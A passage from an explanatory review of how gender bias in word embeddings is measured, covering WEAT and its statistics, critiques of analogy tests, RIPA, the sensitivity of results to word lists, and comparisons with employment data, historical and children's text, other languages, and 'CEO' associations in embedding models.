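$$d=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x,A,B)-\text{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y,A,B)}{\text{std-dev}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

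Suppose, with invented numbers, that "nurse" has an association score of 0.20, "receptionist" 0.16, "CEO" −0.10 and "engineer" −0.14. The mean is 0.18 for the first two and −0.12 for the others, a difference of 0.30. The mean of all four is 0.03, so they deviate from it by 0.17, 0.13, −0.13 and −0.17. The squared deviations add up to 0.0916. Brunet and colleagues specify the sample standard deviation, which divides this sum by the number of words minus one, giving √(0.0916/3) = 0.175. The effect size is 0.30/0.175, or about 1.72.

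By the usual convention in psychology, 0.8 is already a large effect. To find out whether it could be chance, WEAT uses a permutation test. It pools the target words, divides them into two equal lists in every possible way and counts how often the test statistic is at least as large as the observed one. Four words allow six divisions:

| First list | Second list | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| nurse, receptionist | CEO, engineer | 0.60 |
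| nurse, CEO | receptionist, engineer | 0.08 |
| nurse, engineer | receptionist, CEO | 0.00 |
| receptionist, CEO | nurse, engineer | 0.00 |
| receptionist, engineer | nurse, CEO | −0.08 |
| CEO, engineer | nurse, receptionist | −0.60 |

Only the original division reaches 0.60, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. This is the smallest p-value possible with two words per list, because the original division always counts. With three words per list, there are 20 divisions and the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. Caliskan and her co-authors used eight words per list in their gender tests, which gives 12,870 divisions.

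Short lists also limit the effect size. With two words in each list it cannot exceed 1.73, so 1.72 is close to the maximum. The formula also divides by the spread of the scores, so the effect size does not depend on their absolute size. If all four scores were a hundred times smaller, from 0.0020 for "nurse" to −0.0014 for "engineer", the effect size would still be 1.72 and the p-value 1/6. WEAT's effect size measures how cleanly two lists separate, which they can do even when every word is nearly neutral.

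Using GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text, Caliskan and colleagues reproduced every Implicit Association Test finding they tried. Flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. Male names were closer than female names to career words such as "salary" and "executive", and female names were closer to family words, with an effect size of 1.81. Science words were closer than arts words to male terms, with an effect size of 1.24. The human experiments had given 0.72 and 1.47 for these two gender tests, but the researchers warn against comparing the numbers. The subjects in WEAT are words rather than people, so its p-value concerns the choice of words and not a population.

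WEAT compares two groups of jobs, but often the question is about one job. For this the same researchers used a single-category form, which changes the denominator:

$$ES(w,A,B)=\frac{s(w,A,B)}{\text{std-dev}_{x\in A\cup B}\cos(w,x)}$$

The spread now comes from the gendered words instead of the job titles. The 2022 study of web-trained vectors by Caliskan and colleagues used this form, with at least eight words on each side, to find how many common words lean male. This form has the same weakness as the two-list form. If "plumber" had a cosine of 0.30 with every female word and 0.31 with every male word, its score would be the most extreme possible, although the difference is only 0.01.

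### What the analogies prove

The best-known evidence of bias in embeddings is still the analogy in the title of Bolukbasi and colleagues' paper. Subtracting "man" from "computer programmer" and adding "woman" gave "homemaker", using the same arithmetic that turns "king" into "queen".

A researcher who types in "computer programmer" has already chosen where to look. To avoid this, Bolukbasi and colleagues also built a generator that starts with only "she" and "he" and scores every pair of words x and y in the vocabulary:

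$$S(x,y)=\begin{cases}\cos(v_{\text{she}}-v_{\text{he}},\;x-y) & \text{if } |x-y|\le 1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A pair scores high if the difference between its words is parallel to the difference between "she" and "he". The distance limit requires the two words to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, so that their meanings are related. Without it, the best partner for almost any word on the "he" side would be "her", because "her" is so strongly female.

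Ten American crowd workers judged each of the 150 highest-scoring pairs. A majority considered 72 pairs appropriate, such as queen–king and waitress–waiter, and 29 stereotyped. All ten found a stereotype in midwife–doctor, nine in sewing–carpentry and in nurse–surgeon, and six in cupcakes–pizzas. Neither label got a majority for the other 49 pairs, such as lovely–brilliant.

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that because analogy programs exclude the input words, "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor" can never appear, although it is arguably the answer an unbiased embedding should give. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention the exclusion in an appendix, but few readers of the famous examples would know about it. Nissim and colleagues changed the code to allow the input words and reran the queries on the Google News vectors:

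| Query | Input words barred | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to … | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to … | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to … | homemaker | computer programmer |

The right-hand column doesn't prove that the vectors are unbiased, however. When Nissim and colleagues let the method return input words as answers on a standard set of analogies, most of which have nothing to do with gender, accuracy fell from 74% to 21%. The method then gives "man is to king as woman is to king", which doesn't show that "queen" has no gender. It usually returns an input word because the vectors for "man" and "woman" are so close together that subtracting one and adding the other leaves the result close to the starting word.

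In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) attribute the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" to the closeness of "man" and "woman". These two words have a cosine similarity of 0.77, and "computer programmer" and "homemaker" have one of 0.50, while random pairs average 0.13. They argue that the method returned a neighbour of "computer programmer" and that gender had little to do with it. They note that "man is to apple as woman is to what?" gives "apples". This explains why the answer is close to "computer programmer", but not why it was "homemaker" rather than another neighbour. If some other word is closer to "computer programmer", the small shift from "man" to "woman" must have made "homemaker" the answer instead.

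Seemingly minor technical settings, such as vocabulary size, also change the answers. Bolukbasi and colleagues' generator used only the 50,000 most frequent words, which excluded "gynecologist", ranked 51,839th. Nissim and colleagues adapted the generator to complete the analogy "man is to doctor as woman is to" and got "midwife" at the original settings, "nurse" with a vocabulary of 25,000, "gynecologist" with 100,000 and "doctors" with a tighter distance limit. They also describe a study of racial bias in which the researchers accidentally ran a query backwards and, by looking further down the list of answers, still found an analogy that seemed to confirm the prejudice they expected.

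The title analogy is therefore poor evidence that the vectors encode programming as closed to women. But much of the 2016 finding doesn't depend on it. Projections of single occupations exclude no words, and they produce a similar ranking in the Google News and GloVe vectors. "Nurse" is also still the best answer for "she" and "doctor" when the words in the question are excluded. The generator's list is harder to interpret. It can only return pairs of different words, so it cannot pair "doctor" with itself either. The figure of 29 in 150 is the share of stereotypes among the pairs that most resemble she–he, not the share of the vocabulary that is biased. Nissim and colleagues themselves say that embeddings contain human biases and that analogies are the wrong tool for finding them.

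### Why WEAT can overstate bias

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, partly because of the link they proved between word frequency and cosine. Suppose an occupation's vector has length 3 and a dot product of 3 with both "she" and "he", so that the occupation is equally associated with each. If the vectors for "she" and "he" have lengths 4 and 5, the cosines are 0.25 and 0.20, and WEAT wrongly shows a female association.

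Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that this often goes unnoticed with gender, because words such as "woman" and "man" are about equally frequent. The same arithmetic can also hide a bias, since if the occupation did lean towards "he", the longer vector for "he" would make that lean look smaller. The proof therefore shows that WEAT can be wrong in either direction, but not that it systematically overestimates bias.

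Their other objection is that when each target list has only one word, the effect size is always 2 or −2, no matter how small the difference in cosines, if one uses the population standard deviation, as they do. The sign then depends entirely on the attribute words. "Door" came out as more male than "curtain" with the attribute words "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female with "man" and "woman". WEAT assigned both results a p-value of 0.

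That p-value reflects a flaw in the formula more than the strength of the result. Two words can be divided in only two ways. Caliskan and colleagues' formula counts only divisions with a statistic strictly greater than the observed one, which excludes the observed division itself, but their description in words includes "the observed (or greater)" difference. Under that wording, the p-value for "door" and "curtain" is 1/2, which is not significant. Caliskan and colleagues also never used one-word lists. The example still shows the risk of applying WEAT to two or three job titles, and even with longer lists, the effect size doesn't measure how large the differences are.

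As a replacement, Ethayarajh and colleagues propose the relational inner product association, or RIPA. The scores for "nurse" and "architect" in their comparison of text and vectors are RIPA scores. For a single pair of gender words x and y,

$$\text{RIPA}(w)=\frac{w\cdot(x-y)}{|x-y|}$$

With several pairs, the first principal component of the differences takes the place of the fraction's (x − y)/|x − y|. This is almost the projection that Bolukbasi and colleagues used, except that RIPA keeps the original length of w instead of scaling it to one. If skip-gram reproduced its co-occurrence table perfectly, the score would be

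$$\text{RIPA}(w)=K_{xy}\,\log\frac{p(w\mid x)}{p(w\mid y)}$$

where K depends on the gender pair but not on w. The score thus has a meaning in terms of the text, namely how much more likely the word is near "woman" than near "man", and a faint association gets a small number.

RIPA has no test of statistical significance, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say it shouldn't have one. Whether an association is due to chance depends on how often the words occurred together in the text. An association based on a dozen sentences may be noise, while an equally strong one based on ten thousand is not. The vectors no longer contain those counts, so Ethayarajh and colleagues also consider WEAT's p-values misleading.

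RIPA has a better theoretical basis than WEAT but has not replaced it. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) describes RIPA as more robust in theory but uses WEAT because it is the most common, and *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) still calls WEAT arguably the most popular benchmark for bias in word embeddings. Caliskan and colleagues built WEAT to show that text contains the associations psychologists find in people. Researchers later began to treat the score as a prediction of how biased a system would be, though nobody had validated it for that purpose.

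### How much depends on the chosen words

Ethayarajh and colleagues expected RIPA to give similar results for any sensible gender pair, so that replacing man–woman with king–queen would make a negligible difference. Zhang and colleagues made this replacement for 320 professions in the Google News vectors, and the gender association reversed for 91 of them, or 28%.

They then tested several measures with all ten of Bolukbasi and colleagues' pairs. For both RIPA and the simple projection, only about a quarter of the professions kept the same gender with every pair. On RIPA, "surgeon" was male with she–he and female with woman–man. On the projection, "surgeon" was male and "surgeons" female even with the same pair, she–he. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg had proposed a different kind of measure, which takes a word's 100 nearest neutral neighbours and subtracts the share that lean male from the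 share that lean female. On this measure, under 15% of professions kept the same gender across all ten pairs.

RIPA and the projection agreed closely when they used the same gender pair, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the formula stayed the same and the gender pair changed, agreement was only 0.42 to 0.45. The choice of gender pair therefore affects the measurement more than the choice between these two formulas, although the formulas have received more attention.

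The signs can change because the differences between the words in the ten pairs point in only partly similar directions. Their average cosine with one another is 0.5, which is far more than chance but still means an angle of 60 degrees. Two lines at that angle will usually give the same sign to a word far out on one side, such as "nurse", but can easily give opposite signs to a word nearly perpendicular to both. Counting changes of sign over 320 professions gives these nearly neutral jobs as much weight as the strongly gendered ones, so it makes the measures look worse than they are for "nurse". But the sizes of the scores were also unstable, since about two-thirds of the changes of pair moved a profession's score by more than one standard deviation.

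Zhang and colleagues also tested the measures on words whose gender they considered known. With the word pair woman–man, the measure based on neighbours put "compassionate" on the male side, although a widely used psychological inventory from the 1970s lists it as a feminine trait. Across such traits, the projection agreed with the inventory only slightly more often than chance. The results were better for animal names but still not good, partly because some words treated as male, such as "dog" and "lion", can also refer to either sex.

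In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) looked at where researchers get their word lists. They collected 178 lists from 18 widely cited papers and found that seven of the papers had reused lists from earlier work, often with little checking. One list meant to represent women consisted of words such as "nanny", "librarians" and "socialite". A study of occupations that used this list would be circular, because it would define "female" partly by the stereotypes it was meant to measure.

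They also showed that the choice of words could reverse a conclusion. They imagined a study of whether reviewers on the book site Goodreads write more negatively about women in some genres than in others, and compared several lists of female words with a list of unpleasant words. The lists gave similar results in vectors trained on romance reviews, but the results varied widely in vectors trained on history and biography reviews. One list therefore suggested a clear difference between the genres, while another suggested none. The permutation test in WEAT does not account for this, because it only rearranges the words already chosen.

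How the words are paired also affects the result. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the ten gender pairs, so that female words were no longer matched with their natural male partners, the single dominant component disappeared. But when they shuffled pairs for social class, such as richest–poorest, the resulting component explained more of the variation than the one from the proper pairs. A dominant component therefore does not guarantee that the direction represents the intended idea. Antoniak and Mimno recommend inspecting the words at each end of the direction and repeating the measurement with other lists. For occupations, a gender association that appears with she–he, woman–man and a longer list is more trustworthy than a stronger one measured with only one pair.

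### A line with two ends

All of these measures place words on a line between female and male. According to *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022), most measures of bias in language technology compare just two groups. Stańczak (2023), in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, describes gender more broadly, as a combination of how people identify, how they express their gender, how others perceive them and what society expects.

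This limitation makes a score of zero ambiguous. An occupation might score zero because the texts rarely mention anyone's gender, because they mention women and men equally, or because they associate the job with people who are neither. One could add a third list of words for non-binary gender, but Caliskan and colleagues left non-binary gender out of their 2022 study because methods for representing it from text are still at an early stage. Antoniak and Mimno add that lists of first names are a poor substitute for gender, since a name does not show how a person identifies.

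The method is also harder to apply to languages with grammatical gender. The English word "nurse" has one form, so its gender association can only come from context. Spanish has the feminine "enfermera" and the masculine "enfermero", and articles and adjectives agree with them, so many nouns have a gender association because of grammar alone. A researcher would have to separate grammatical gender from stereotype before using a projection to measure stereotypes about nurses.

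## Which occupations lean male or female, and how well this matches the workforce

When Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupation words onto the line from "he" to "she" in the Google News vectors, these were the most extreme:

| Rank | Closest to "she" | Closest to "he" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | homemaker | maestro |
| 2 | nurse | skipper |
| 3 | receptionist | protege |
| 4 | librarian | philosopher |
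| 5 | socialite | captain |
| 6 | hairdresser | architect |
| 7 | nanny | financier |
| 8 | bookkeeper | warrior |
| 9 | stylist | broadcaster |
| 10 | housekeeper | magician |
| 11 | interior designer | fighter pilot |
| 12 | guidance counselor | boss |

Most of the words on the female side are common jobs in care, offices and hairdressing. The male side includes "warrior" and "magician", which few people do for a living, and "protege", which is not a job. This partly reflects how broadly the researchers defined an occupation. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) took its occupations from US census categories instead. In the same vectors, its most male words were "carpenter", "mechanic", "mason" and "blacksmith", and its most female were "nurse", "midwife", "librarian" and "housekeeper".

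Bolukbasi and his co-authors also asked ten American crowd workers whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The Spearman correlation between their answers and the projections was 0.51, on a scale where 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The Google News ranking had a higher correlation, 0.81, with the ranking from a second set of vectors, trained with GloVe on web pages, so the gender associations are not specific to one newspaper collection or one program. The weaker match with the crowd may partly reflect the coarse scale, since ten votes allow only eleven scores and many occupations must tie.

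### Comparing the vectors with employment figures

Caliskan and colleagues compared the gender associations of 50 occupation words with the percentage of women in each job, using 2015 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The correlation was 0.90. They call such associations "veridical", meaning that they reflect how women and men are actually distributed across jobs. Other comparisons found a much looser match:

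| Study | Vectors | Employment figures | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliskan and colleagues | GloVe, web pages | US, 2015 | 0.90 |
| Garg and colleagues | word2vec, Google News | US, 2015 | 0.68 |
| Garg and colleagues | GloVe, web pages | US, 2015 | 0.36 |
| Garg and colleagues | GloVe, Wikipedia and newswire | US, 2015 | 0.29 |
| *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* | GloVe, Wikipedia and newswire | UK | 0.57 |

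Garg and colleagues report r², the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, so the table shows its square root. Measured by r², employment accounts for 81% of the variation in the first row and 13% in the third, although both rows compare American employment figures for the same year with GloVe vectors trained on web pages.

The gap is most likely due to the choice of words. Garg and colleagues got almost identical scores when they replaced their own distance measure with cosine similarity, so the distance measure isn't responsible. But their list of single-word occupations includes several with other common meanings, such as "guard", "operator" and "collector", and even includes "retired". Ambiguity probably also explains why the British study found "secretary" among the occupations most associated with men, even though most secretaries are women. In newswire text, the word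 often means a government minister, as in "secretary of state". A list of unambiguous titles would give a higher correlation, but it would also make the vectors look more accurate than they are for the vocabulary as a whole.

### Are the vectors simply accurate?

If "nurse" is close to "she" because most nurses are women, one could argue that the vectors reflect the labour market rather than bias. The correlation of 0.90 is the best evidence for this argument. Garg and colleagues also found that, in the Google News vectors, occupations with about equal numbers of women and men scored near zero. They fitted a line that converts a score into the odds that a worker is a woman. By that line, a score of 0.10 corresponds to a workforce about 86% female, and a score of −0.10 to one about 12% female.

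They conclude that the vectors match the size of the imbalance in each job as well as its direction. The fit doesn't support the claim about size, because they chose the slope of the line to match the employment figures. The fit would be just as good if every score doubled, so it can't show whether the vectors exaggerate the real division of labour.

A more informative test in the same study compares how well employment and stereotypes predict the vectors' gender lean. For 44 occupations, Garg and colleagues used the share of women in the job and the crowd ratings of stereotypes that Bolukbasi and his co-authors had collected. Separately, the ratings explained 66% of the variation in gender lean and the employment shares explained 41%. When they put both into one regression, the ratings still predicted gender lean, but the employment shares were no longer a statistically significant predictor.

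Garg and colleagues then looked at residuals, the differences between actual scores and the scores predicted from employment shares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of women in nursing predicts a score of 0.08 and the vector's actual score is 0.13. The residual is 0.05, so the word is more female than the employment share predicts. They calculated one residual for each occupation's vector and another for its crowd rating, and found a correlation of 0.65 between the two. When an occupation's vector differed from what employment predicted, people's stereotypes of it tended to differ in the same direction.

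These occupations had the largest residuals in the vectors:

| More female than employment predicts | More male than employment predicts |
|---|---|
| nurse, housekeeper, gardener, clerk, librarian, sailor, judge, artist, dancer, painter | secretary, mechanic, musician, architect, janitor, carpenter, broker, geologist, accountant, economist |

The vectors overstate some gender imbalances in the workforce and understate others. "Nurse" is even more female than its strongly female prediction, and "carpenter" is more male than its male-dominated workforce predicts. "Sailor" is less male than predicted, although most sailors are men, and "secretary" is less female than predicted.

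The test is somewhat biased against the employment figures. Crowd workers rated the words themselves, but the employment figures come from census categories that the researchers had to match to words by hand. They matched both chemical and electrical engineers to "engineer", for example. A poor match weakens the correlation with employment without affecting the correlation with the ratings, and it can also make the two sets of residuals more similar. Poor matching can explain the result for "secretary" but not for "nurse", which means nearly the same thing as its census category. The vectors do contain information about the workforce, but the claim that they contain only this information looks wrong.

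Even an accurate association could be harmful. A vector that perfectly reflected the share of women in nursing would be no evidence about whether a particular man is a good nurse. It would also describe only one country at one time, and software can keep using the same vectors for years after the workforce changes.

All of these comparisons used static vectors, but newer ones mostly test language models. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) compares models with both US employment figures and human stereotype ratings for 106 occupations, and *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) uses 2025 US employment figures for 15. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied WEAT, an older test, to job titles and job descriptions in two current text embedding models and again found stereotyped associations.

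### Two centuries of books

Garg and colleagues tracked the gender associations of occupations over time using separate word vectors for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, trained on American texts and scanned books. On average the occupations leaned male, but from the 1950s onwards this lean shrank steadily as women's share of the same jobs rose.

Their regressions cast doubt on their claim that a given score means the same thing in any decade, so that −0.05 always corresponds to a workforce about 12% female. The slope that converts scores into employment fell from 47 in the 1910s to 22 in the 1990s. With regression lines through the origin, a score of −0.05 would mean about 9% women in the first decade and 25% in the last. The slopes are uncertain enough that some of the fall could be chance. Scores also matched employment only loosely in every decade, with r² between 0.11 and 0.30.

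"Nurse" was the most female occupation in all nine decades, and "architect" and "surveyor" were always among the ten most male. Other results are hard to believe. "Mechanic" was among the ten most female occupations in the 1920s and "dentist" in seven of the nine decades, although nearly all American dentists were men for most of the period. This may be because an occupation word takes on the gender of everyone mentioned near it, including customers and patients. *Sexist textbooks* (2024), an analysis of 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries, gives the example "he went to the doctor", where simply counting gendered words near job titles would suggest that the doctor is male. Garg and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from single words.

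The results for adjectives depend less on any single word. Adjectives for intelligence, such as "logical" and "thoughtful", leaned strongly male early in the century and moved towards women, especially after the 1960s. Adjectives for appearance showed no significant trend. Gender associations across all the adjectives also changed sharply between the 1960s and 1970s, at the height of the women's movement in the United States, though the timing alone doesn't prove the movement caused the change.

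Jones, Amin and colleagues (2019), in *Stereotypical Gender Associations in Language Have Decreased Over Time*, used text going back to 1800 to measure how much closer lists of words for career, family, science and arts were to male words than to female ones. The average size of the four differences fell by almost two thirds, from 0.054 in the first decade to 0.019 in the last. Career and science still leaned male at the end, and family and arts still leaned female.

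The career–family gap narrowed because female words moved closer to career words and male words moved closer to family words. Men did not become less associated with careers, nor women with family. Jones et al. had predicted a larger shift for female words, because women entered paid work faster than men took on housework, but they found no significant difference between the two shifts.

The study measures broad fields, so it can't show what happened to "nurse" or "engineer". Its science list also includes "NASA", an agency founded in 1958, so the list cannot have worked the same way throughout the period. The study doesn't independently confirm the results of Garg and colleagues for the twentieth century, since both teams used vectors from HistWords, a project that relied heavily on Google's scanned books. Jones and his co-authors note that even a completely unbiased author would have written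 more about women in science as more women became scientists. The trend may reflect changes in the world, in attitudes or in who got to publish books.

### What children say and hear

Children learn about jobs before they can read a newspaper. Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, trained vectors on seven collections of English, four of them by or for children. The children whose speech they used were three years old on average. These were the three most female and three most male occupations in each collection:

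| Source | Millions of words | Most female | Most male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children talking to parents | 2.6 | maid, nurse, teacher | manager, pilot, excavator |
| Parents talking to children | 5.8 | nurse, librarian, cook | athlete, plumber, gardener |
| Children's books | 4.6 | dressmaker, maid, nurse | police, engineer, barber |
| Children's film and television | 6.7 | veterinarian, librarian, nurse | actor, cook, pilot |
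| Adults on the telephone | 3.1 | librarian, nurse, waitress | mechanic, guard, inspector |
| Books for adults | 40.3 | maid, waitress, nurse | machinist, administrator, excavator |
| Film and television for adults | 2.1 | interviewer, cook, teacher | analyst, guard, pilot |

Only 82 of the study's 306 job titles appeared in any of the collections, and only 17 appeared in all seven, though the researchers describe the study as covering more than 300 occupations. Of the 82, 62% leaned male. How strongly a title leaned male had a correlation of 0.53 with the share of men in that job in US figures for 1998. In the children's own speech, the correlation was 0.46, based on 28 jobs, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.71. The associations were about as strong in the child collections as in the adult ones.

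Most of the associations for single occupations were not statistically significant, which is understandable because even the largest of these collections is far smaller than the text used to train the Google News vectors. "Cook" is one of the most female jobs in parents' speech but one of the most male in children's television. In the children's own speech, "sheriff" is the fourth most female occupation, and "excavator" probably refers to the digging machine rather than a job. The results for "nurse" are more convincing because it was among the six most female jobs in six of the seven collections.

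Parents' speech to children also lacked the stereotype that links women with home and men with work. In most of the collections, female words were closer to home words and male words closer to work words, with an effect size of 0.76 across all seven. In parents' speech the effect was −0.13, which is indistinguishable from zero. Charlesworth et al. suggest that parents at home often say things like "mommy needs to work" and "daddy comes home soon", so mothers and fathers appear equally often with both kinds of word. The children's own speech had an effect of 0.69, but this narrowly missed statistical significance, so it is weak evidence that they had learned the association elsewhere.

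Occupations leaned less male in the more recent collections. However, the oldest collections are all books and the newest are all film and television, so the difference may come from the medium.

### Languages other than English

Nearly all of this evidence is about English. In languages with grammatical gender, articles and adjectives agree with the noun, so feminine nouns, even those for objects, share many context words with one another and with words for women. *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (2019) attributes the gender associations of such nouns to this agreement and notes that they look much like social bias in the vectors. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) reports that grammar has a larger effect than stereotypes about subjects such as science and art. Reducing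 every word to its dictionary form before training may weaken the grammatical effect, but it may also weaken the stereotypes.

*Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019) proposes a geometric way to separate grammatical gender from meaning. The usual gender direction in these languages mixes the two, so the method estimates a second direction for grammatical gender and subtracts from the first whatever lies along it. The remainder is at right angles to the grammatical direction and should mostly reflect whether a word refers to women or men. Suppose the usual direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the second number represents grammar. Removing it leaves (0.8, 0), so a masculine and a feminine noun that differ only in the second number now get the same score. The grammatical direction is hard to find because a noun such as "water" has no partner of the opposite gender to compare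 it with. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) continues work on this problem.

Lauscher and Glavaš (2019), in *Are We Consistently Biased?*, took a simpler approach. They translated the WEAT word lists into six languages and included both the masculine and feminine forms of words that have them, such as German "Freund" and "Freundin" (friend). Their tests cover fields of activity rather than single jobs. In the table, a positive effect size means career, maths or science leans male, and figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

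| Wikipedia in | Career vs family | Maths vs arts | Science vs arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.83 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| German | 1.59 | (0.46) | (0.05) |
| Spanish | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.16 |
| Italian | 1.72 | 1.00 | (0.10) |
| Croatian | 1.83 | (0.72) | (0.13) |
| Russian | 1.87 | (0.59) | (0.37) |
| Turkish | 1.85 | −0.88 | 1.72 |

The career–family test used the same English first names, such as Paul and Lisa, in every language, so its consistent results may not show that the association is universal. In Turkish or Russian text, those names presumably belong mostly to foreigners. Results in the other two columns, which used translated words, differ widely. In Turkish, maths leaned female and science strongly male. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so the translated lists lost some of their clearest gender words. The scores also depend on the program used. On English Wikipedia,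 the science–arts score was 1.30 with fastText but only 0.39, and not significant, with a version of word2vec. The table is therefore poor evidence that German speakers hold weaker stereotypes than Spanish speakers.

Lewis and Lupyan (2020), in *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages*, used word vectors to measure how strongly each language associates men with careers and women with family, and compared this with Implicit Association Test results from more than 650,000 people. Languages with stronger associations tended to have speakers with stronger implicit stereotypes. Speakers also tended to have stronger stereotypes if their language made more gender distinctions in job titles, Lewis said in an interview quoted in The Swaddle's *Languages with greater gender biases have speakers with greater gender biases*. More women went into science and engineering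 in countries whose languages associated men less strongly with careers, according to WIA Report's *Does Language Play a Role in Implicit Bias Against Women* (2020).

In an announcement from Carnegie Mellon University, Lupyan calls the results correlational but argues that they suggest a causal influence, because the relationship persists under various controls. Lewis notes in the same announcement that critics have questioned the reliability of the Implicit Association Test. The study can't establish causation. A culture that keeps women out of paid work will produce texts and people with the same stereotype, even if neither influences the other. The study also compares only 25 languages, and related languages with a shared history are not fully independent cases.

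The same caution applies to research, described by the British Psychological Society, that found more gender prejudice in word vectors for languages with grammatical gender than in those for genderless languages. The researchers controlled for differences in development and gender equality between countries, but agreement between nouns and adjectives could still explain part of the result.

More recent work has extended the tests to other languages and kinds of text. In 2025, *Detecting gender bias in Arabic text through word embeddings* applied WEAT and DirectBias to occupations in media and online text from the Arab region, where women hold 11% of managerial positions. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2026) trained vectors on tweets from different countries and US states. It found that the gender associations of some groups of words tracked related gaps between women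 and men, whereas four randomly chosen groups never accounted for more than 9% of the variation in any gap. The study uses statistics from around 2018, and its data include as few as 98,000 tweets for some countries.

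## CEO and other words of status: what the associations show about power

"CEO" and "assistant" differ in rank as well as in kind of work, unlike "nurse" and "carpenter". The gender associations of "CEO" and "assistant" may therefore show how text connects gender with both power and jobs.

### Scores for "CEO" and its neighbours

In static word vectors, "CEO" is more strongly associated with men than with women. Caliskan and colleagues (2022) studied GloVe vectors trained on web text and listed the 1,000 most frequent words with a male effect size of at least 0.5, and the 1,000 most frequent with a female effect size of at least 0.5. The male list includes "CEO", "chairman", "boss", "manager", "leader" and "leadership". The female list includes "nurse" and "Teacher", but hardly any titles of authority apart from royal ones such as "queen". "Secretary" and "assistant" are on neither list.

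The researchers then sorted each list into 11 clusters of similar words. "CEO" fell into a cluster of men's names, which they interpreted as a link between men's names and corporate power. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they clustered the male and female lists separately, so "CEO" could never have joined the women's names. It does show that "CEO" occurs in the same contexts as personal names, as do "Mayor", "Bishop" and "actor", which are in the same cluster. "Boss" and "manager" fell into a sports cluster with "coach" and "league", so some of their association with men may come from football and baseball rather than offices. "CEO" has no sports meaning, so its association with men is easier to interpret.

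Text-embedding models agree with one another less. Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Text Embedding Models*, scored how much more strongly nine models associated job titles with "woman" than with "man", and with "girl" than with "boy". Positive scores are female. These are some of their results for words of status:

| Model | Status words closest to the male end | Other results |
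|---|---|---|
| Amazon Titan | manager, captain | "secretary" is the most female title, at about 0.15 |
| BAAI BGE | boss, CEO, manager | "sheriff" is among the most female titles |
| Cohere Embed | captain, manager | |
| Voyage 01 | chief | "secretary" is among the three most female titles |
| OpenAI ada-002 | manager | "CEO" leans female |
| Llama 2 70B | none | every title leans female, "boss" only weakly |

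The scores from the last two models do not show that these models associate women with corporate power, since "construction worker" also has a female score above 0.20 in Llama 2. When every title leans the same way, the cause probably lies in the vectors for "woman" and "man" rather than in the jobs. The order of titles within a model is more informative, and in ada-002 "manager" is still the title nearest the male end. The odd result for "sheriff" may have occurred because the BAAI model is the Chinese-language version and the researchers gave it English words.

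### A search for "ceo"

The GDELT Project's *Gender & Race In ChatGPT's CEO Stories* describes a small test of what such an association might do in a search engine. The project, which monitors news around the world, put it on its blog without a date. It was probably 2023, because a follow-up post quotes the chatbots Bing Chat and Bard under the names they had that year. The project asked ChatGPT for 16 stories of about 50 words, four each about a white male, white female, African American male and African American female CEO. An embedding model then ranked the stories by their similarity to the query "ceo":

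| Subject of the stories | Range of similarity | Average |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.647–0.669 | 0.663 |
| African American men | 0.643–0.655 | 0.650 |
| African American women | 0.604–0.632 | 0.622 |
| White women | 0.607–0.631 | 0.619 |

All eight men ranked above all eight women. Only one of the 12,870 ways to split 16 stories into a top half and a bottom half puts every man in the top half, so this is unlikely to be luck.

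But the stories differ in more than gender. All four about white women mention glass ceilings, while those about white men are mostly about running the company. The GDELT Project's follow-up, *Just Who Is A CEO*, acknowledges that the embedding model might be neutral about gender and place leadership at work closer to "ceo" than the struggle to get there. The project had isolated gender a day earlier by using sentences that differed only in their pronouns, and men had come first there too. Pronouns therefore seem to matter by themselves, though we don't know how much of the gap between the 16 stories they explain.

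The test used one query and one embedding model, which the post doesn't name, and ChatGPT wrote all the texts. The lowest-ranked man scored only 0.011 higher than the highest-ranked woman. Documents in a real collection vary much more in relevance than these stories, so a gap that small might reorder few of them, mainly those with similar scores.

The GDELT Project contrasts embedding search with keyword search, which looks for the letters "ceo" and ignores the person's gender. A keyword search would still return mostly men if most articles about CEOs are about men, but it would not rank an article lower for containing the word "she", as an embedding search might.

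### Three conclusions and the evidence they need

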